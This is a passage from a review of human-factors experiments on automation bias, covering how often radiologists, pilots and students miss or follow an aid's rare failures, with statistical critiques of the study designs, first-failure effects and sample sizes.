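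The errors in another radiology study came from real software. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software's marks and once without them, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one harmless structure in ten of the scans and only true aneurysms in the other ten. The radiologists recommended a follow-up examination for 48% of the false findings when they saw the marks and 36% when they did not. This difference was not statistically significant, but there was a significant difference among the three least experienced readers, who recommended follow-up for 73% with the marks and 33% without them.

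Kim and colleagues call their 50% false-positive rate extraordinarily high and estimate that in practice about 16% of scans would have a false positive. They assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the software finds 91.2% of these patients and wrongly flags 16.5% of the others.

However, a flagged scan was less likely to be a false alarm in the study than in practice. On the same assumptions, about 1.8% of all scans in a clinic would carry a true flag and 16.2% a false one, so about nine in ten flagged scans would be false alarms. In the study, every scan had a flag, and half of the scans had a false one. The readers therefore had more reason to believe a flag than they would at work, even though the aid failed three times as often. If they adjusted to this, the study would overstate commission errors. For these errors, the share of the aid's alerts that are wrong may therefore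 be a more useful measure than the share of all cases it gets wrong.

### Correct advice before the first failure

Experimenters also decide when the failures occur. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists first read ten other mammograms with correct suggestions, to make the system credible. The aid therefore failed in 12 of 50 cases (24%) over the whole session. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct examples for the same reason. In the other two medical studies with known error rates and conditional errors, wrong advice could appear from the first case.

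If an aid is right on g cases and wrong on b, and the cases come in random order, a participant sees an average of g/(b + 1) correct cases before the first wrong one. A physician given three of each would see an average of 0.75. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues would see about 12, including the ten correct cases at the start, if the wrong suggestions were spread at random over the last 40 mammograms. Someone whose aid fails once in 1,000 cases would see about 1,000. Starting with ten correct cases can make participants trust the aid, but it cannot reproduce years of work with an aid that is almost always right.

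The order of an aid's correct and incorrect suggestions may matter little within a short session. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which this order did not affect whether physicians accepted later diagnostic suggestions. Such an experiment may be too short for people to form a firm expectation about the aid.

A warning that the aid "is not perfect" could increase checking in a laboratory even if participants have no clear idea of the failure rate. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received information about AI errors said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not received it. Among participants who had noticed errors, the two groups gave similar estimates of how much of the advice was wrong (24.4% and 20.5%).

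### Comparing the experiments

The table lists the experiments roughly in order of how often the aid failed. The last column shows how often participants made the same error when they had no aid or did not receive the wrong advice.

| Experiment | Cases per person | Share of aid failures | What participants knew about the aid | Conditional error rate | Without the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
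| Mosier, Palmer and Degani, pilots | 1 engine fire | 1 false recommendation | – | 75% | 25% |
| Skitka, 80 students | 100 | 12% | Not fully reliable; gauges always right | 41% omission, 65% commission | 3% omission |
| Skitka, 144 students | about 50 (estimate) | about 24% | Highly but not perfectly reliable; gauges always right | 31% omission, 54% commission | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | 50 | 24% | Ten correct suggestions first | 80% (inexperienced) to 55% (very experienced) | 20% to 18% |
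| Akhtar and colleagues, physicians | 6 | 50% | 20-hour course on AI, including its errors | about 38% (estimate) | 9.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, radiologists | 20 | 50% | Five correct examples first | 48% | 36% |
| Atman and colleagues, residents | 15 | 50% | Instruction to judge each case independently | 33% | 16% |

In the three experiments where the aid gave wrong advice in half of the cases, conditional error rates were between 33% and 48%. Most of the rates in experiments with less frequent failures were higher. People may therefore catch more failures when failures are frequent, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this pattern could arise even if the frequency of failures had no effect.

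Participants can differ widely even when the aid fails equally often. In the study by Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents chose the wrong next step in 55% of cases with a wrong estimate, compared with 11% for advanced residents. But Mosier's team found in 1998, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. An analyst correcting for experience cannot assume that experts always miss fewer failures.

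How the advice is presented can matter just as much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Physicians who were right at first changed their answers to follow wrong advice 35% of the time. The rate was 8% when the advice had no supporting citation and 65% when it had one. This 57-point gap is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest conditional error rates in the table.

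The experiments also differ in when participants see the aid's advice. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the software's marks before the original scan. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before they saw the AI's feedback, and incorrect feedback lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 points. People who have already given an answer may be less willing to change it, so the same aid could produce different error rates depending on when its advice appears.

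The experiments count different kinds of errors. Students failed to press a button or pressed one when they should not have, physicians gave a wrong diagnosis, and radiologists recommended an unnecessary examination. Subtracting the last column of the table from the conditional error rate removes some of the differences in difficulty, leaving 50 percentage points for the pilots, 38 for omission errors in the first student experiment and 12 for the radiologists who looked for aneurysms. This subtraction does not adjust for time pressure, the effort of checking or how plausible the wrong advice looked.

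Comparisons within one study can have the same problem. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a radiology experiment in which one set of advice was wrong in 24% of cases and another in 73%. The first came from ChatGPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions, and the second from ChatGPT-4o, which worked from the images. ChatGPT-5 had better input, so its errors may be more convincing, and readers could miss more of them for that reason alone.

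To isolate the effect of failure frequency, an experimenter would have to give similar people the same task and the same wrong advice, and vary only the number of cases where the aid is correct. This is easier in a simulated cockpit, where a participant can handle a hundred events in about an hour, than with diagnoses that take more than ten minutes each.

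## One aid failure in a half-hour flight simulation

In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and his colleagues varied how often an aid failed while people did the same tasks in a simulated cockpit. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in total and four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

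### Between 6 and 21 failures per session

Participants did three tasks at once. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. An aid also monitored the gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer away from its normal position. The aid usually lit a red warning and fixed the problem within four seconds. When the aid failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the malfunction ended by itself, so people who missed it had no sign that anything had gone wrong.

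The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the aid would handle the gauges. They added that the aid was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

The aid missed 2 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (12.5%) for some participants and 7 (44%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. A session thus contained 6 failures, 21, or a number in between. Every block had 16 malfunctions, so the experiment changed aid-failure prevalence without changing target prevalence, which the mammogram studies could not do.

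People with the alternating aid caught clearly more of its failures from the second block on, and more than 80% after the fourth. The detection rate stayed low among people whose aid had a constant failure rate. The number of failures does not explain the difference, because each person with the alternating aid had encountered 45 failures before the experimenters switched the aid off near the end, which is also the average of the 20 and 70 in the two constant conditions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to a mindset that people form when they first use a device and that becomes more fixed if the device keeps behaving the same way.

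The comparison between the two constant conditions is a more direct test of prevalence. It showed no significant difference, although one aid failed three and a half times as often as the other, and the authors found this somewhat surprising. But if the 24 participants were divided evenly, each of these conditions had only six people, and even the more reliable aid failed 12.5% of the time, which is not rare.

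Participants did respond to a much larger change. In the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the aid stopped working altogether, and they had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Those who had worked with a constant aid then caught a larger share than before, but still a smaller share than the other group. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when people had only the gauges to watch, without the competing tasks, they detected malfunctions very efficiently regardless of the aid's reliability.

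Readers could object that no airline would install an aid that misses one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman's team suggested that complacency could also limit performance with an aid that was between 99% and 100% reliable, but had not tested one.

### A single failure per session

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman answered the objection by having the aid fail only once in a half-hour session. They divided 36 participants into three groups. One group did all three cockpit tasks, another only watched the gauges, and the third did a simpler visual monitoring task. For comparison, participants also monitored without the aid in a short practice block with one malfunction.

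In the group with all three tasks, 83% detected the malfunction in the practice block and 58% detected the one that the aid missed, so the conditional error rate was 42%, compared with 17% for manual monitoring. More people caught the aid's failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten. The simple monitoring task showed the same decline, but people who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late.

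This decline makes the manual figure a doubtful baseline. The practice block was short, so nobody had to stay alert for 25 minutes before the malfunction appeared. Some of the 25-point gap could come from the longer wait rather than the aid. A fair comparison would need a group that monitored manually for the full half hour with a single malfunction.

The gap is also uncertain because the groups were small. If both percentages describe the same 12 people, ten caught the practice malfunction and seven caught the aid's failure. The smallest p-value an exact paired test can give for a difference of three people is 0.25, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

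Molloy and Parasuraman showed that many people miss a failure even when it is the only one. The aid failed once for everyone, so they did not test whether making failures rarer makes people more likely to miss them.

### Two failures in 40 minutes

In a larger study, *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made one miss and one false alarm and was otherwise right. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm, giving conditional error rates of 66% and 33%.

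People overlooked the miss twice as often, possibly because, unlike a false alarm, it gave them no reason to look at the evidence. The order of the two failures may also have contributed, because someone who had just noticed one automation error might have watched more closely for another.

Eye tracking showed that people who detected the failures looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often. Participants' trust in the automation fell if they noticed a failure and rose if they did not. Operators who overlook failures can come to underestimate how often the aid fails.

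The miss rate of 66% is higher than the 42% that Molloy and Parasuraman measured, but the difference is weak evidence about the effect of prevalence. The searches may have been harder to check than gauges, and the study had no group whose automation failed often.

### Experiments that varied the failure rate

Several experiments have compared aids with different failure rates. May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people who monitored manually.

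Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, came closest to realistic failure rates. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an aid monitored several displays. In one experiment, the aid failed in 13%, 2% or 0.3% of cases. Participants with a highly reliable aid were less likely to catch its failures and took longer to respond. A harder monitoring task made detection worse, and participants who trusted the aid more monitored it less well.

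Monitoring also got worse over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation on what appear to be the same two studies, describes a continuing decline among people who monitored highly reliable systems. A later review of the experiment contradicts both accounts, stating that time on task had no effect. If the decline is real, it suggests that even a long laboratory session would underestimate the errors of someone who has used a good aid for years.

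The most detailed figures come from a Berlin laboratory study, *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012). The experimenters randomly assigned 65 engineering students to five groups of 13. All did the same three cockpit tasks as Parasuraman's participants, in three ten-minute blocks, each with 16 malfunctions. One group had no aid. The other four had an alarm that missed 5, 4, 2 or 1 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, depending on the group, and never gave a false alarm. The alarm showed only that something was wrong, so the student still had to find the gauge and reset it. The experimenters warned the students that the alarm was imperfect but did not say how often it failed.

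| Alarm failures per block | Aid-failure prevalence | Students' estimate of prevalence | Conditional error rate | Per-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 16 | 31% | 33% | 25% | 7.9% |
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 28% | 29% | 7.4% |
| 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 20% | 42% | 5.3% |
| 1 of 16 | 6% | 13% | 49% | 3.0% |

The conditional error rate nearly doubled as failures became one-fifth as common. An analyst who applied the first row's 25% to an alarm that fails in 6% of cases would predict a per-case error rate of 1.6%, about half the 3.0% in the last row.

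However, the differences in detection between the four groups were not statistically significant. The group with the rarest failures encountered three per person, or 39 in total, and missed 19 of them. The group with the most frequent failures encountered 195 and missed 49. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two groups would run from about 7 to 40 percentage points. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, which widens the interval and could easily make it include zero. The analysis also treated the groups as four unordered categories. A test for a steady trend would have had a better chance of finding one, since the four detection rates rise in order of failure frequency.

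Data on where the students looked support the trend. In the fuller account of the experiment, *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (2014), the two groups with the most reliable alarms spent a small and stable share of their time looking at the gauges. Students with the least reliable alarm and those without an alarm looked at the gauges more and more. These changes appeared only while no alarm was active, when a student has to decide whether to trust the lack of an alarm.

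Small changes in how often a student looks at the gauges can produce large changes in the error rate, because each malfunction lasted at most ten seconds. Suppose a student looks every T seconds, where T is more than 10, and recognises every malfunction present at that moment. That student catches 10/T of the malfunctions. A student who looks about every 13 seconds would catch 75% of them, and one who looks about every 20 seconds would catch 51%. If the pointer stayed out of place until someone reset it, both students would catch every malfunction, one of them a few seconds later than the other. The conditional error rates from this simulation therefore depend on the ten-second limit, and an analyst should not apply them to a plant where a fault stays visible for an hour.

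Looking at the gauges more also takes attention away from tracking. Students with the least reliable alarm began with the most accurate joystick tracking of any group but got worse over the three blocks, while all the other groups improved. So it can be sensible to look at the gauges less when the alarm is good. Together, the students and their alarm detected between 91% and 96% of malfunctions, while students without an alarm detected 73%. Onnasch and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, in which people and their aid performed better together as the aid became more reliable. When the aid's reliability was below about 70%, people did worse with it than without it.

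After two blocks, in which the alarm had failed only twice, students in the group with the rarest failures estimated that it missed 13% of malfunctions, twice the true share. Skitka's students, who had also received a warning, overestimated the failure rate too. The experiment is therefore a cautious test of the effect of rarity, because the true failure rates in the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 5, while the students' estimates differ by a factor of only about 2.6.

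### One expectation for several aids

Another large experiment found almost no effect of reliability. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people three automated displays to watch at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. People caught about the same share of failures on each display and divided their attention about equally among the three. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, a ratio similar to that in the near-perfect study.

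The experimenters conclude that people who watch several automated displays trust or distrust the system as a whole. This would reconcile their result with the Berlin one, where each student had only one alarm, with one failure rate. If the three displays handled equally many events, the system failed about 17% of the time overall, and participants may have watched even the best display as if it failed that often. Experimenters studying how people treat an aid that rarely fails should therefore avoid placing it next to one that often does. At work, too, an operator's bad experience with one aid could make them check a better one more carefully.

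Most of these monitoring experiments measured omission errors. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* examined commission errors, using simulated recordings of a fetus's heart rate. Participants worked with a low-reliability system, a high-reliability system, or one that gave a single incorrect alert. Nobody in the single-error group rejected that alert, so the conditional error rate was 100%. If the group had 20 people, for example, the 95% confidence interval would still extend down to 84%.

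Participants' reported trust did not differ between the three systems. Asking people how much they trust an aid may therefore not show how readily they would follow it when it is wrong.

### The number of participants a single failure requires

An experiment with one failure per person yields only one yes-or-no result for each. In Molloy and Parasuraman's multitask group, 7 of 12 people caught the failure. The 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is 32% to 81%, so the true conditional error rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 68%. In the near-perfect study, roughly 25 of 73 people identified the miss. The interval there is 24% to 46%, which puts the conditional error rate between 54% and 76%.

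If p is the share of people who catch the failure, the number of participants needed for an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

This gives about 375 people for a p of 58% and about 350 for a p of 34%. An experimenter who does not know p in advance should plan for the largest value, 385, which occurs when p is 50%. Testing 385 participants for half an hour each would take more than 190 hours, not counting instructions and practice.

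When failures are frequent, a study needs fewer people for the same precision, but the number of people doesn't fall in proportion to the number of failures each person meets. If each person meets m failures and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many failures as it would if all answers were independent. With 20 failures per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the study would need about 1,850 failures. That takes 93 people, about a quarter of the 385 needed when each person meets only one failure.

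Testing whether rarity itself raises the error rate requires two groups, one with many failures and one with a single failure. If people miss 40% of failures when failures are common and 60% when there is only one, a study that scores one failure per person would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 50% and 60%, it would need about 385 in each. Scoring many failures per person in the group where they are common can reduce the number of participants somewhat, but the single-failure group still needs many people.

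Running the same people through several single-failure sessions does not solve the problem, because after the first failure they know that the aid can fail. Testing each person on only one failure also cannot show how errors are distributed across people. A conditional error rate of 42% could mean that everyone has a 42% chance of missing any failure, or that 42% of people never check and the others always do. If the same operator later faces two failures, the chance of missing both is 18% in the first case and 42% in the second. A risk analyst estimating the chance of repeated errors would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

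## The first failure and later ones in cockpits and process control

People who have never seen an aid fail can miss its first failure far more often than its later ones. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found this in a simulation in which an aid twice failed to report a fault. Among participants who had only heard that such failures might occur, 80% missed the first fault and 22% missed the second. If the aid had failed 20 times and 22% had missed each later fault, the average miss rate would have been 25%, and that average alone would not show how many people missed the first.

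If people miss a share q₁ of first failures and a share q₂ of later ones, an experiment with m failures per person will report

average = q₂ + (q₁ − q₂)/m

The more failures the experimenter plants, the less the first one affects the result.

The first failure can matter much more at work than in the laboratory. Suppose failures occur at random, and each operator meets λ of them on average in a career. The share of all failures that are somebody's first is then (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. That share is 10% if the average operator meets ten failures, 63% if the average is one, and 95% if it is 0.1, in which case most operators retire without meeting any. With the miss rates above, operators in the last group would miss about 77% of failures, three times the laboratory average of 25%. The radiologist in the opening example meets a failure every month, so hardly any of those failures would be a first.

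### First and later surprises in flight simulators

The largest collection of data on first events comes from aviation. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) wanted to predict how often pilots would overlook unexpected events under the procedures planned for NextGen, a programme to modernise US air traffic. They found 34 studies with unexpected events in realistic flight simulators, 25 of which gave enough detail to classify the events. An event counted as a "black swan" if it was the first or only abnormal event in the study, and as a "gray swan" if the pilot had already met another abnormal event.

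| Location of the event | Missed, first event | Missed, later events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 48% | 29% |

Wickens and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing the total number of missed events across studies by the total number of events, so larger studies counted for more. They compared the counts with chi-square tests and treated p-values below 0.1 as significant, instead of the usual 0.05, because they considered a lenient threshold appropriate for an exploratory analysis of few studies.

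For events outside the window, the difference between first and later events would be statistically significant by any common standard, so the lenient limit hardly matters there. But the result is less certain than it looks, because the test treats events as independent and one pilot may have contributed several.

A bigger problem is that most of the studies contributed only first events or only later ones, so the two columns come mostly from different experiments. In many of the studies with first events, pilots flew with a highway-in-the-sky display, which shows the planned route as a path and draws the eyes down into the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of first events outside the window with this display and 33% without it. The overall rate was 50%, so about three quarters of these events must have come from flights with the display.

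Without the highway-in-the-sky display, pilots missed 33% of first events and about 23% of later ones, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 27. On flights with a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's forward view, pilots missed 37% of first events and 40% of later ones, so first events were not missed more often. None of these flights had a highway-in-the-sky display. The pooled data therefore support only a modest first-event effect in the cockpit, and using the ratio of 48% to 29% as a correction factor would partly correct for the highway-in-the-sky display.

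Only some of the events were aid failures. The events included an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path, and a warning light or severe-weather alert on the instrument panel. An aircraft on the runway can surprise a pilot who has no aid, and a pilot who overlooks a warning light has missed a working alert. This might help explain why first events inside the cockpit were no harder to notice than later ones, though Wickens and colleagues found that result surprising and suspected that other differences between the studies were responsible.

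They had also hoped to include accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant accidents the crew eventually noticed the problem, so there was no miss rate to calculate. A simulator study has to limit how long a pilot may take to notice a problem, and its miss rate depends on that limit, as it did for the gauges in the Berlin alarm experiment.

### Expectancy in a model of noticing

The main purpose of the meta-analysis was to test a computer model of where pilots look. The model, N-SEEV, moves a simulated gaze around a cockpit. Each area attracts the gaze according to a weighted sum:

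attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much an area stands out, and effort is how far the eyes must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the pilot expects something to change there. Value depends on how important the task served by the area is and how relevant an event there would be to that task.

The model then places an unexpected event somewhere in the scene and records how long the gaze takes to land on it. The gaze moves twice a second, and if it has not reached the event within 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. Wickens and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each condition. They set expectancy to 0 for a first event and 0.2 for a later one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

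In a simplified version of the model, a small change in how often pilots look at an area has a large effect on how many events they miss there, as with the Berlin gauges. In 7.5 seconds the gaze lands on 15 places. If each landing has the same independent chance p of hitting the event, the miss rate is (1 − p)^15. A p of 9.3% gives a miss rate of 23%, and a p of 4.5% gives 50%. Pilots who look at an area half as often because they expect nothing there would miss more than twice as many events.

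Wickens and colleagues compared the full model with the pooled data in six conditions. The predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

This is limited support for the model. The observed rates ranged from 23% to 55%, so a guess of 39% for every condition would have been off by at most 16 points. With only six conditions, a correlation of 0.73 or stronger would arise by chance about once in ten tries. The test was also not fully independent. Wickens and colleagues took the 7.5-second limit from an earlier experiment, but they note that it gave the best correlation with the meta-analysis.

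The model did worst at predicting the size of the first-event effect. It predicted a gap of about 10 points between first and later events outside the window, but the observed gap was 27. Wickens and colleagues offer the uneven use of the highway-in-the-sky display as one explanation. Removing the flights with that display leaves a gap of about 10 points, close to the model's prediction, which fits this explanation well.

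Their other explanation is that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones. In the model, a pilot who has never seen a failure expects one slightly less than a pilot who has seen a few. In some theories of how people judge probabilities, very small probabilities do not follow the same straight line as larger ones, and people might pay no attention to an event they regard as impossible. If so, an experimenter could not find the error rate for a first failure by extending the trend from aids that fail in 30%, 12% and 6% of cases.

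Such a model appeals to risk analysts because it can produce numerical predictions for procedures that nobody has flown yet. For example, Wickens and colleagues predicted that a pilot responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft with the help of a traffic display would miss 52% of first events outside the window. The prediction rose to 83% if the pilot was also handling an engine failure. Both figures assume a single pilot and depend on the part of the model that fitted the data least well.

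### A wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

A pilot who misses an event may have been looking elsewhere, whereas an operator at risk of a commission error sees the aid's advice and has to find evidence against it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on commission errors by Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Both used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, the same kind of task that Bahner and colleagues used.

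The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, an alarm turns red and the aid displays a diagnosis. The participant must then order a repair. To check the diagnosis, the participant can click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking takes time away from these tasks.

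Because the readings stay hidden until someone clicks on them, the computer can log everything a participant opens. For each fault, the experimenters worked out which steps were needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis. The easiest faults required two readings, others required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two test interventions in the system. Manzey and colleagues measured checking as the share of these steps a participant completed before ordering a repair. This measure counts a reading as checked if the participant opened it, even if they paid no attention to it.

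The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also recommended actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed its plan. The experimenters told students with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours, followed by a wrong one.

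Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, a conditional error rate of 43% (95% confidence interval about 29% to 58%). Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The number of students who followed the wrong advice did not differ significantly among the three versions of the aid (6, 7 and 5).

While the aid was correct, the students had completed 93.5% of the necessary checking steps, and this share did not decline over time. They skipped more steps when checking took more work, completing 98% for the easiest faults and 91% for the hardest. But 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had completed every step needed to reject it.

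### The effects of earlier failures and successes

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid. It gave half of them 5 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one, and the other half 20. Half of each group had already seen one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All students expected to work for five half-hour blocks, so they could not tell that the final failure marked the end.

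| Correct diagnoses just before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students were about four times as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if it was the first wrong one they had seen. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03 for this difference. An exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a value just under 0.05.

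The longer run of correct diagnoses did not increase errors. Among students without an earlier failure, the error rate was lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 36 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The experiment rules out a large increase within two hours, but it cannot show what happens after several thousand correct diagnoses.

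Aid-failure prevalence is not very useful for describing a first failure. The aid gave some students one wrong diagnosis out of 6 and others one out of 21, so prevalence was 17% or 5%, but none of these students had seen the aid fail before.

An early failure also did more than change students' estimates of how often the aid fails. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone with no other information, estimates the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong as (b + 1)/(g + b + 2) after g correct and b wrong ones. This gives 14% after 5 correct diagnoses, and 9% after one wrong diagnosis and 20 correct ones. A student following the rule should have trusted the aid less in the first case, but 27% of students followed the wrong advice in that case, compared with 9% in the second. The groups are too small to prove much, but the pattern fits the idea that seeing a failure changes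 how people use the aid, whatever its average reliability.

The students' trust and checking support this. Trust dropped sharply after an early failure and took most of the session to recover, but checking did not return to its earlier level as trust recovered. Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had met an early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary steps throughout, compared with 92.0% for the others.

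This gap of about five points could help explain a fourfold difference in errors, because one omitted reading can be enough to hide a wrong diagnosis. If each fault required three steps and students never skipped more than one of them, completing 92.0% of the steps would leave 24% of diagnoses without a full check, compared with 8% if they completed 97.4%.

The warning before the session did not have the same effect as a failure, since everyone had received it. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) likewise concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency in novices or experts. Practice with an aid that is always right gives people no reason to keep checking it.

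Bahner and colleagues tested whether failures during training would help. They trained 23 engineering students, split into two groups, on the life-support task. For one group, the aid failed to report two of the ten training faults. The other group was only told that failures might occur. In the test, the aid reported nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| | Heard about failures | Met two missed faults in training |
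|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the group that had only heard about failures correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 9, so the true rates could be quite different, but the drop is still large. This group seems to have learned about as much from a single unreported fault during the test as the other group learned from the training.

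The training did not reduce commission errors, however. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault of the test, and 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then everyone had seen the aid fail to report two faults and had learned to keep watching the gauges while the alarm was silent, but not to question a diagnosis.

People may therefore react to the first failure of each kind as if the aid had never failed. Foroughi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people treated three displays of different reliability as a single system. Those displays all did the same job, whereas an alarm and a diagnosis are different functions, which could explain why distrust spread in one experiment and not in the other. In the flight simulator data, a "later" event could be the failure of a different system from the one that had failed before, so the pooled rate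 of 29% may be higher than the rate for a second failure of the same kind.

In these similar simulations, the conditional error rates for first wrong diagnoses were 74%, 43% and 20%, a wider range than the difference between first and later failures in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Differences in practice may explain some of this range. The experiment with the lowest rate had two practice sessions, and *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that students had to pass a 45-minute test of manual diagnosis before they could take part. To get a first-failure rate from this research, an analyst would have to decide which participants most resemble the operators at the plant.

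None of these experiments shows how long the benefit of an earlier failure lasts. The longest gap in the second experiment was two hours, and Bahner and colleagues tested people on the same day they trained with the aid. If the benefit fades within a year, an operator whose last failure was three years ago may respond much like someone who has never seen one. The share of failures that catch people unprepared would then be larger than the formula at the start of this section implies.

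### Checking everything and still following the aid

Some students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had opened all the evidence against it. They may have noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid more than the readings, or they may have clicked on the readings without taking them in.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues provided weak evidence for inattention. While the aid was right, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as the others. When the aid was wrong, students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than before, but those who followed the aid did not slow down. They probably would have slowed down too if they had noticed that the readings contradicted the aid.

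In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The students then had to report what the aid had suggested, which readings they had checked and what those had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong advice:

- 6 had not completed all the necessary checks
- 4 had completed them but could not correctly recall what they had seen
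- 1 had completed them and knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but could not give a clear reason for following it

Three of the four with incorrect recall said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. The same can happen when people search for rare targets. The evidence from recall is not conclusive, because a student who saw the low flow, misjudged it and accepted the diagnosis might later remember a flow that matched the diagnosis.

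In signal detection terms, a student who opens a reading without processing it can have near-zero sensitivity even though the log shows a complete check. The student who knew of the contradiction but did not act on it is closer to having a very strict criterion for rejecting the aid's advice.

A rule that forces operators to open every relevant reading would therefore prevent only some commission errors. In the first experiment, it could have helped at most the 7 students with incomplete checks, leaving 11 of 42 (26%) following the wrong diagnosis instead of 18 (43%). In the second, the overall rate could have fallen from 12.5% to 5.7% at best. Both estimates assume the students would have paid attention to the extra readings, which is doubtful if they opened them only because of a rule.

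An experiment that measures only how much people check could also miss part of the effect of rare failures. Operators who have confirmed hundreds of correct diagnoses might pay less and less attention to their checks while still making as many as on the first day, so their logs would look the same.

### An aid that goes silent or gives a wrong answer

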